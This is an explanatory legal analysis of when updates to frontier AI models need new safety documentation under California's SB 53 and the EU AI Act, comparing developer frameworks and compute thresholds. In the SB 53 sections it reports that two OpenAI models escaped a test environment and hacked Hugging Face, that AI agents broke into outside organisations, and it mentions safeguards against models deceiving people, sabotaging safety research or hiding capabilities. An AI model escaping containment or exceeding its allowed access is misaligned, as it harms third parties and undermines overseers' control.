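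The 2025 framework did set two numerical limits for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 5% of restricted biology and chemistry queries, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. These limits would have helped identify substantial modifications, though they weren't meant for that. An update that raised the answer rate on restricted queries from 2% to 6% would have exceeded xAI's own limit, and xAI would have struggled to call the change insubstantial.

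Neither number is in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026. The new version doesn't name California's law either, though its footnotes cite the EU's Code of Practice. xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and may run smaller tests to determine whether an "evaluation report update" is required. It lists four occasions for such tests:

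- the release of an updated model
- a serious incident
- a use or integration that materially increases risk
- reason to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has materially changed

Like OpenAI's lighter tests, these are occasions when xAI might look at a model again. xAI says it will document the results of its assessments, but it does not promise in that sentence to publish them.

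The two companies' wording is so similar that both probably took it from the EU Code. METR (2025) also released an example framework, drawn mainly from the Code, that any developer can copy freely. Using one framework for both jurisdictions saves work, but the EU material covers when to revise an existing report. California requires developers to say which modified models need a report before anyone outside the company can use them, and a company that starts from the EU text can easily miss that requirement.

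Anthropic's announcement of its Frontier Compliance Framework summarises how the framework handles risk categories, capability tiers, mitigations, model weight security and safety incidents. The summary doesn't mention substantial modifications. Elsewhere in the announcement, Anthropic proposes that a federal law require updated documentation "if models are substantially modified". Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* used the phrase "substantially revised". Anthropic defines neither phrase.

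Anthropic is more specific about its voluntary practice. Its *Transparency Hub* (2026), updated that July, states that the company publishes a system card or addendum "with each new model family release". Read literally, this would leave out a new version within an existing family. The statement describes what Anthropic usually does, not a legal criterion, so it should not be taken as the company's answer under paragraph (6).

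The table compares these texts. "Prompts a check" means that the company may test the model again, not that it promises a report.

| Document | Capability gain | Change in risk | Compute used | New release | Stated test for California's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Counts for models under the EU Act | Counts for models under the EU Act; otherwise prompts a check | Not mentioned as a test | Prompts a check | None |
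| xAI, December 2025 | Prompts a revision of the framework | No | No | xAI may share benchmark results after major releases | None |
| xAI, June 2026 | Not listed separately | Prompts a check | No | Prompts a check | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 (voluntary practice) | No | No | No | New model family | Not the purpose of the document |

Whether an update counts as a substantial modification depends heavily on the criterion. The next table applies four possible criteria to invented updates of a model that took 3×10^26 operations to train. The compute column uses the EU's one-third threshold for downstream modifiers, which is 10^26 operations for this model.

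| Update | Material capability gain? | Material increase in risk? | More than a third of the original compute? | New model family? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations of extra training raise a cyberattack score from 40% to 55%; sold as a point release | Yes | Arguable | No | No |
| 10^22 operations of training change the tone; sold under a new family name | No | No | No | Yes |
| The developer removes a safety classifier and leaves the weights alone | No | Yes | No | No |
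| 1.2×10^26 operations of extra training leave all test scores about the same | No | No | Yes | No |

No update meets all four criteria, and each criterion excludes at least two of the updates. The first and third updates should matter most under SB 53 because they could affect the chance of a catastrophe, but a criterion based on compute or product names would exclude both.

### Who can challenge a developer's reading

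Only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, but customers, competitors and other agencies can complain to the attorney general.

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. According to the text in AGORA, a large developer can incur a penalty by failing to publish a required document, breaking its own framework, making a prohibited false statement or failing to report an incident. The law has no rule for counting violations. If a company deployed an update without the report that its own criterion required, the attorney general could allege both a failure to publish and a breach of the framework, and seek up to $2 million. That is 0.4% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers.

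No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. Both rules exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement is not exempt.

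Suppose a company announces that an update "was not a substantial modification under our framework". If the framework has a clear criterion for substantial modifications and the update met it, the statement is false, and the company would have to show that its mistake was honest and reasonable. Without a criterion, the statement is much harder to prove false. The ban on false statements doesn't apply to a company that says nothing.

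The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a company that sincerely misreads its own criterion and publishes no report has still broken the publication requirement, although its sincerity might reduce the penalty.

Violations are harder to detect than to penalise. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) also finds that the law has no dedicated regulator and doesn't require continuous validation or monitoring for drift in a model's behaviour. Both criticisms apply especially to updates because, unlike the launch of a new model, an unreported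 update may leave no public trace.

SB 53 also doesn't require developers to record a decision that an update needs no report. Its five-year retention rule covers only the unredacted versions of documents that a developer publishes with redactions. A careful company would still keep a dated note of each decision and the test results behind it, because the note would be its best evidence of good faith.

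Employees may be the most likely source of a case. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe the developer violated SB 53 and tells the attorney general. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A communications employee who noticed a missing report might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

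No California agency has a clear power to define "substantially modified" by regulation. According to the California State Assembly's account of the amendments, an earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Lawmakers replaced that power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology, but these needn't address "substantially modified". The department must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered, and it would be sensible to consider the same for modifications. For now, a binding definition would have to come from the Legislature or a court.

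New York could be the first to define a substantial modification, because its amended RAISE Act creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can make rules. That office's definition wouldn't be binding in California, but a developer that sells the same model in both states would find it awkward to defend a looser definition in California. The independent audits in Illinois's act should later let outsiders ask how a company applied its own test.

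### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of violating SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the case as a possible first test of the law. The model came with a system card, so the Midas Project didn't accuse OpenAI of failing to publish a report. It claimed that OpenAI had ignored its own safety commitments, so the dispute was about who gets to interpret a developer's wording.

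OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* card presents this rating as a precaution. The Midas Project argued that the rating required further safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding capabilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

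OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on proxy tests and internal experts' judgment. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant.

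Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. OpenAI's position is also hard to check because the company acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

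OpenAI may be right about what its framework was supposed to mean, but it published its clarification together with the model that depended on it, too late for outsiders to object. A developer with a vague criterion for substantial modifications could likewise deploy an update and then explain that its framework was never meant to include updates of that kind, and a developer with no criterion could deploy the same update without having to explain.

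The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. That November, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* that California was still at the beginning of implementation, with open choices such as how detailed frameworks should be.

A similar complaint might be harder to bring today. The Midas Project relied on the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI's May 2026 text designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its California document. A company that breaks a promise made only in a separate, voluntary policy may not have violated the framework that SB 53 requires. The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk could still apply, but so would the good-faith exception.

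### Proposals to change SB 53

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. In July, two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident triggered none of the law's disclosure rules. One likely reason is that SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

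OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Neither The Next Web nor *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a definition of "substantially modified". The proposal would give developers more evidence about a new version before they deploy it, but they would still decide whether it needed a report. OpenAI made the request in the final days of California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act on it.

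Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra requirements could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, though they might also be necessary. OpenAI made much the same point in 2025 when it warned Governor Newsom that early-stage teams often can't absorb compliance costs. This concern is relevant to any statutory definition of a substantial modification. Smaller frontier developers now have some freedom to interpret the phrase, but a strict definition would bind them as firmly as OpenAI unless lawmakers exempted them.

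Two other proposals could affect the question indirectly. They are among four California bills that OpenAI endorsed on 9 September, when the bills were awaiting the governor's decision. According to Forkast, SB 813 would mandate independent AI risk assessments and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. An outside assessor could at least ask a developer why it had treated an update as minor.

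Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes obligations for developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The obligations would apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a law would cover more models and updates, but it would leave out companies below both financial thresholds, including many of today's smaller frontier developers.

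### Whether developers should write the test

One argument for developer-written criteria is that only the developer knows what it changed, how much compute it used and how the new version did on unpublished tests. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as relying on frontier companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk practices, while government bodies check their claims. A company can also tie its criterion to its own risk tiers and tests, which no statute could do for every developer.

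The other attraction is flexibility. Anthropic argues for "flexible, lightweight requirements" that can change as good practice develops. A fixed rule could become outdated or, like a compute threshold, miss important updates. A stricter law might also never have passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. OpenAI now presents the resulting laws as a foundation for national policy. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, welcomes how California, New York and Illinois are moving the country toward a common baseline.

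A developer, however, has an interest in a narrow criterion, because each report takes staff time, may delay a release and gives critics something to quote. Even a company acting in good faith will tend to prefer wording that leaves it discretion. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's low demands to Nolan: a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change it when necessary instead of violating it.

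Companies' records also can't be reliably compared when their criteria differ. If one developer publishes eight reports in a year and another publishes two, the first may have changed its models more or may have a broader criterion. A common definition would remove that doubt, though companies would still disagree about borderline updates.

The frameworks are the best evidence on this question, and they support the critics. OpenAI and xAI could have chosen almost any reasonable test, but they published none for California. Flexibility is a good reason to let each company choose its own test, but not to let it go without one, because the attorney general then has little to check the company's decisions against.

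A usable criterion can be short. For example, a developer could commit to publishing a new report whenever an update moves a model into a higher risk tier, raises its score on a named weapons or cyberattack test by more than ten percentage points, or removes a safeguard that the last report relied on. The first hypothetical update above would qualify because of its test score, and the third would qualify if the last report had relied on the classifier. The ten-point threshold would be arbitrary, and a company could pick a test on which its models rarely improve. But outsiders could see the threshold and the test, and criticise them before the next update.

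## Testing the original developer's update against EU rules

A developer that updates its own model can ignore the EU's one-third threshold for modified models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use that threshold only to decide when downstream modifiers take on the duties of a "provider". The original developer is already a provider, because the EU AI Act uses that word for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market.

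If a model took 3×10^26 operations to train and another company trains it further with 1.2×10^26, that company becomes the provider of the modified model because it used more than a third of the original amount. When the original developer does the same training, the result still counts as the same model, and other rules determine the developer's obligations.

Under the Commission's approach, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pretraining run. Anything the developer later builds from that run is part of the same model, whether the work happens before or after release and whether the developer's own staff or a contractor does it. A point release on the same base is therefore not a new model, however much it improves on the previous version.

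The phrase "substantial modification" is also confusing because it means something different here than in California. Article 3(23) of the Act defines it for AI systems, the products that companies build around models. A change qualifies if the provider didn't plan for it in the conformity assessment, the formal check on high-risk systems, and if it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. General-purpose AI models don't go through that check, so the definition doesn't help decide whether a model update needs documentation.

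### Where one model ends and the next begins

The Commission describes the large pretraining run as the foundational run that uses a large amount of data to build a model's general capabilities. Training on newer text, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o in January 2025, would normally fall within the existing model's lifecycle. The guidelines set no upper limit on later training, so on a literal reading, a developer could use more compute after the original run than during it and still have one model. The Commission could reply that a later run of that size was itself foundational.

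The Commission would regard two products as one model if they came from the same pretraining run, even if their version numbers differ. Similar perplexity scores, like those of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, don't prove a shared base, and only the developer can say for certain whether there is one.

The guidelines use a broad meaning of "model" because distillation, quantization and the merging of weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A quantized copy is the same model, but a distilled one is harder to classify because it may have had its own large pretraining run, so it would be safer to document it as new. The guidelines also leave open which lifecycle a model belongs to when the developer merges weights from two base models.

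The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A challenger could cite recital 97 of the Act, which says that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". The Commission relies on that sentence only for companies that modify someone else's model. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so for now a developer can plan according to the lifecycle rule.

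Training compute can still matter to the original developer because the Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model carries systemic risk, which triggers the strictest duties, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a developer used 8×10^24 FLOP on pretraining and 10^24 on post-training, then plans an update that needs another 3×10^24. The total will be 1.2×10^25, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will exceed the threshold. It may argue that the model is far from the most advanced, which should be fairly easy for a model of that size today, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

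### Keeping the technical documentation current

Article 53 of the Act requires providers to keep two sets of documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, one is for the authorities and covers the model's architecture, training, testing, data, computing resources and energy use. The other is for downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model, and includes information such as intended tasks, acceptable use, input and output formats, and what they need to integrate the model. The provider must keep both up to date throughout the model's lifecycle.

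The Act doesn't explain how to do this for a point release. The EU's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), which developers can voluntarily sign to demonstrate compliance, gives more detail. Signatories must revise their documentation to reflect "relevant changes", including those in updated versions of the same model. They have to do this whenever something in the document is no longer correct. If an update adds audio output or changes the acceptable use policy, the developer has to revise the documentation even if the update used no training compute. A new system prompt that only makes the model chattier probably leaves every entry correct.

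The chapter doesn't specify how many days signatories have to make the revision. It requires them to keep each earlier version until ten years after the model went on the market, regardless of when they revised it. If a model went on the market on 1 September 2026 and the developer replaced its documentation in 2030, it could discard the old version in September 2036.

Downstream providers are entitled to the current version of the documentation. They can also ask for further information they need to understand the model or meet their own duties, and a signatory must normally supply it within 14 days.

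A point release of a model below 10^25 FLOP usually requires only the revised documentation and the training-data summary. Providers of free and open-source models must publish the summary, but they don't have to keep the two sets of documentation unless the model carries systemic risk.

### Refreshing the public training-data summary

Every provider must publish a summary of the content it used to train its model. The summary covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, so a point release can make it out of date. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a provider that trains its model on additional data to update the summary every six months if that data changes what the summary should contain, or sooner if the change is "materially significant".

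Suppose a developer publishes its summary on 1 September and releases minor updates in October and November, each trained on a little more fine-tuning data of the kinds the summary already describes. It can cover both updates in a single revision by 1 March. If it trains a December release on users' conversations for the first time, its answer to one of the template's yes-or-no questions changes. That change looks materially significant, so the developer should publish the new summary alongside the release.

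The notice gives no figure for "materially significant", and the template's categories are broad. For text, a provider chooses between less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. A developer that had used 9 trillion tokens could add half a trillion without changing its answer, but adding two trillion would move it into the top category. Providers also use the template to report the latest date of data collection, which would change for a model with a newer training cutoff.

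Several versions can share one summary if its contents would be identical for all of them. Otherwise, the summary for a new version only needs to cover the extra training data and link to the original. Updates that involve no training, such as a rollback or a new system prompt, don't affect the summary. Documents the model looks up while answering don't affect it either, unless the model learns from them.

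The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the template notes that providers must use it whether or not they signed the Code. The completed summary is the most useful EU document for outsiders because it must name the model versions it covers and give the date of its last update. If it doesn't list a point release that the developer has sold for seven months, outsiders have good reason to ask why.

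### When a systemic-risk model needs an updated Model Report

The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules for Model Reports. These are the safety documents that signatories give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. In the report, the developer must justify its conclusion that the model's systemic risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The developer therefore defines in advance some of the conditions that trigger new documentation, much as large developers do under California's law, but under the Code the AI Office also has a copy.

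After an update, the developer has to ask whether it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. Measure 7.6 gives five examples of such grounds:

- one of the conditions the developer listed has come about
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for instance through further post-training, more tools or more computing power per answer
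- the model's use, or its integration into products, has changed materially
- a serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one
- new evidence or better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong

The second example also covers changes that leave the weights alone, so a developer that gives a model new tools or lets it reason for much longer may need to update the report, even though California's law probably wouldn't require it. The last two examples can require an update even when the developer has changed nothing.

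It isn't entirely clear whether a safety improvement requires new documentation. OpenAI's October 2025 update changed how ChatGPT responded to people in distress, and the Code lists public mental health among the risks to consider. Read literally, the Code covers any material change in a model's tendencies, for better or worse. But it is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and better answers to distressed users hardly undermine an earlier finding that the risks were acceptable. The second reading seems better, but a developer can rely on it only if it has tested the new version and found that nothing else got worse.

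If the grounds exist, the developer must carry out a full risk assessment, though it can reuse any earlier parts that are still appropriate. When the developer deliberately changed the model, it must finish the assessment and the updated report before making the change available. When an incident or new evidence prompted the assessment, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, so a developer that releases a materially stronger version every month would be testing almost continuously.

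The developer must give the AI Office access to an updated report within five business days of its managers approving the update. For a new model, the developer must provide the report by the time the model goes on the market. The developer may delay either document by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it immediately supplies an interim report. The interim report must justify accepting the risks, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe the decision to proceed and any material changes to the wider risk landscape.

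#### The six-month check

The Code adds a periodic duty for models that are among a developer's most capable on the market. The developer must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months unless one of three exceptions applies:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed since the last report
- the developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month
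- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the developer has identified

The first exception is narrower than it looks because it omits the word "materially". Suppose a model scores 40% on a cyberattack test and four small updates each raise the score by three points. The developer might reasonably treat each update as immaterial and leave the report unchanged. After six months the score is 52%, so the exception doesn't apply and the next report must include the whole 12-point gain.

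The second exception could weaken this check considerably for a company that releases a stronger model every few weeks, as the largest developers now do. The Code doesn't address what happens if the planned release is delayed, but the sensible reading is that the exception then lapses and the report is due. None of the three exceptions excuses a developer from updating the report when a deliberate change has undermined the justification.

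### The "similarly safe or safer" route

Appendix 2.2 of the Code lets a developer assess a version by comparing it with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have completed the full assessment, with a Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to believe its risks are unacceptable. Under the Code, developers are presumed to know their own models well.

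For each systemic risk, the new version then has to pass three tests. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the harm could happen. The version's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, although the developer can disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference in design, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

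An update that makes the model's tone warmer might pass easily. If the reference scores 62% on a cyberattack benchmark and the new version 62.4%, the difference is probably noise. At 70%, the developer would have to show that the extra capability doesn't materially increase the risk, which is difficult when the benchmark measures cyberattacks. Removing a safety classifier could fail the third test even if every benchmark score stayed the same.

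According to the Code's glossary, these comparisons are between single versions, so a developer can compare a point release with the version it replaces. A version that passes doesn't need outside evaluators or a published summary of its Model Report, and is no longer subject to the six-month check. The developer still needs to cover that version in a Model Report and justify the comparison there.

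A developer could try to exploit this test by comparing each version with the last, so that small increases add up unnoticed. The conditions for a reference model limit this, because a version that never went through the full assessment can't serve as the reference for the next one. If a model no longer qualifies as a reference, for example because evidence emerges that its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another or apply the full rules to the versions that relied on it.

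### The same point release on an old base and a new one

A hypothetical company has signed the Code and put Model 4 on the EU market on 1 September 2026, after training it with 2×10^26 operations. It plans to release Model 4.1 on 1 December. Model 4 scores 40% on a cyberattack test and Model 4.1 scores 55%. In its Model Report for Model 4, the company wrote that its acceptance of the cyber risk would no longer hold if the test score exceeded 50%.

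In the first scenario, the company makes Model 4.1 by post-training the old base with another 10^24 operations. Model 4.1 counts as the same model, but its new score meets one of the company's own conditions for an update, so the company must update the Model Report before the release on 1 December. If the tests take 20 business days, they must begin by 3 November, even with no time set aside to write up the results. The company can reuse its analysis of biological weapons if nothing relevant has changed. If its managers approve the updated report on Thursday 26 November, the AI Office must have it by Thursday 3 December, two days after the release.

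In the second version, the company pretrains a new base with 2.5×10^26 operations and sells the result under the same name, with the same scores. Because the base is new, Model 4.1 is now a new model. The company had to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the training would exceed 10^25 operations, so if it allocated the compute on 1 June, the notification was due by 15 June. It must also give the AI Office a complete Model Report by 1 December. If an interim report is accepted, the complete one can follow as late as 22 December.

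| | Old base | New base |
|---|---|---|
| Status of Model 4.1 | New version of Model 4 | New model |
| Systemic-risk notification | Already made for Model 4 | Needed, probably months before release |
| Technical documentation | Revise the existing documents | Document the new model in full |
| Keep that documentation until | 1 September 2036 | 1 December 2036 |
| Training-data summary | Update within six months, or at release if the new data is materially significant | Publish by 1 December |
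| Model Report | Update before release, because the risk acceptance no longer holds | Complete report, whatever the scores |
| AI Office has access by | Five business days after approval | The day of release |

The two routes require similar amounts of work for a release with a large gain in capability, but they differ much more when the change is small. If Model 4.1 changed only the tone and left the cyberattack score at 40%, the company could release it on the old base without first updating the Model Report. It would normally cover the change in the six-month report, due by 1 March 2027. On a new base, the same change would require a new notification, new documentation and a complete Model Report, although users might not be able to tell the two releases apart.

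### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

| Document | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | On request | Nothing required; the Code encourages disclosure |
| Training-data summary | The published version | All of it |
| Model Report and updates | Complete, except for redactions that national security law requires | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
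| Detailed records of tests and safeguards | On request | Nothing required |

The Model Report contains far more than a typical system card. According to Samwald and colleagues, it includes the system prompt, a comparison of the model's versions, all test results that bear on systemic risk, at least five random samples from each relevant test, and plans for developing the model over the next six months. Each update must also have a version number and a changelog explaining what the developer changed and why.

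Signatories have to make little of this public. They publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive material. If a developer publishes no addendum after a point release, outsiders can't tell whether it updated its Model Report privately, decided that no update was due, or broke its commitments. California requires much less content in its transparency report, but anyone can check whether the report exists.

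A published addendum doesn't prove compliance, because a developer could publish test scores without sending the AI Office the updated justification that the Code requires.

### Who must comply, and how enforcement stands

The Act applies to every provider that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Code's more precise rules, including the six-month check and the five-day deadline, bind only its signatories. A company that hasn't signed must still keep its documentation current, publish the training-data summary and, for a systemic-risk model, continuously assess and reduce the risks. It gains some freedom over format and timing but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, without relying on a code the Commission has already accepted. Even for signatories, following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

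The duties began on 2 August 2025, and for the first year the AI Office treated signatories that hadn't yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. This leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the office's enforcement powers took effect. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) says the Commission adopted detailed rules for these proceedings on 20 July.

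A later law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the Omnibus was still under negotiation, noted that the delay didn't directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose AI models.

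Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before 2 August 2025, but a new base gets no such extension. Under the lifecycle rule, a point release in late 2026 on a base first sold in 2024 therefore seems to still count as an old model, with several months left to comply. That is an odd result for a heavily retrained release, and a developer would be unwise to rely on it without asking the AI Office.

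The AI Office began using its powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and says that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* describes separate requests to more than 30 AI companies about copyright, including the training-data summary. In September, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

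The best-known cases concern security incidents rather than late paperwork for an update. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office questioned the two companies after their AI agents had broken into outside organisations during the summer. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays Bloomberg reporting that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December 2026 or slip to January.

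## Testing a modification of someone else's model against the EU one-third threshold

Different rules apply when a company modifies a model it didn't develop. The AI Act doesn't specify when such a company takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission answers this in section 3.2 of its guidelines, in three steps:

1. The modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.
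2. As an "indicative criterion", the Commission expects a change of that size when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.
3. If the modifier can't be expected to know the original's compute and can't estimate it, a fixed figure replaces the third. The figure is a third of 10^25 FLOP (3.3×10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 (3.3×10^22) if it isn't.

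The 10^23 in the last step is the amount of training compute above which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or make images or video from text.

Before calculating whether a modification meets the threshold, a company should check that it is a downstream modifier. A contractor working for the original developer isn't one. Fine-tuning through an API is less clear, because the customer supplies the examples while the developer usually keeps the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. A customer who never receives the weights therefore has a good argument that the developer made the modification.

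The rules apply only if the company also puts the modified model on the EU market. Selling access or offering a download counts. Internal use also counts if the model is essential to a service the company provides to others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

It isn't clear how far a company can rely on being under a third. The European Commission's FAQ treats the figure almost as a rule, and says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". But step 1 concerns change to the model, and compute is only an indication of that. The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge reads the third as a presumption and encourages companies to consider whether a significant change has occurred. A company that stays under the threshold probably faces little risk from the AI Office at present. Its position would be weaker if its own tests showed that a small fine-tune had given the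 model a dangerous new ability.

### When the fallback applies

The fallback threshold applies only if the company modifying the model neither knows the original model's compute nor can estimate it. Otherwise the company must use the one-third threshold, which is usually much more lenient.

| Original model | Original compute | A third of it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not systemic-risk | 6×10^24 | 2×10^24 | 3.3×10^22 |
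| Systemic-risk | 3×10^25 | 10^25 | 3.3×10^24 |
| Systemic-risk | 3×10^26 | 10^26 | 3.3×10^24 |

In the top row, the fallback threshold is 60 times lower than one third of the original model's actual training compute, so a modifier has a strong incentive to find or estimate that compute. The fallback would be higher than the actual third only for unusual models, such as one that the Commission has designated as a systemic-risk model even though it took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. A company that could estimate such a model's compute would have to use its estimate instead of the fallback.

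The original developer may not have supplied the model's training compute, since that figure belongs in the documentation for the authorities. But downstream companies should receive the number of parameters (roughly, the model's weights). That number and the token range in the public training-data summary can be enough for a useful estimate of the compute.

### Estimating training compute

The Commission's annex gives two methods. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

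C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak they achieved. Suppose a company runs 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for ten days, or 864,000 seconds. The annex uses a peak of 9.89×10^14 operations per second for this chip. At 30% utilisation, the total is about 2.6×10^23 FLOP.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four to guess. In its cost estimates, the research group Epoch AI assumes 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of text generation. At 10%, the same chips would perform only 8.5×10^22 operations in ten days. A modifier should therefore measure its utilisation, which it can do more easily than an outsider.

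The architecture method counts operations from the design of the model. For large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every token, the annex gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes roughly 6 × P × D FLOP, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. By this formula, a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens took about 6.3×10^24 FLOP to train.

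Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a company can't lower its total by training in 8-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit.

Estimates need to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. The modifier may be estimating both the original and the modification. If each estimate can be off by 30%, the true ratio could be on either side of a third when the estimated ratio is between about 18% and 62%. The guidelines don't require a company in that range to assume it has crossed the threshold, but it should keep a record of its method and assumptions.

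#### What counts

The annex defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, or to determine whether a model has it, the developer has to use a broader, cumulative count that generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Computation | In the cumulative count? |
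|---|---|
| Training passes that update the weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Earlier training behind weights the developer reused or merged | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the larger "parent" model used in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
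| Safety tests and other diagnostic work | No |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | No |

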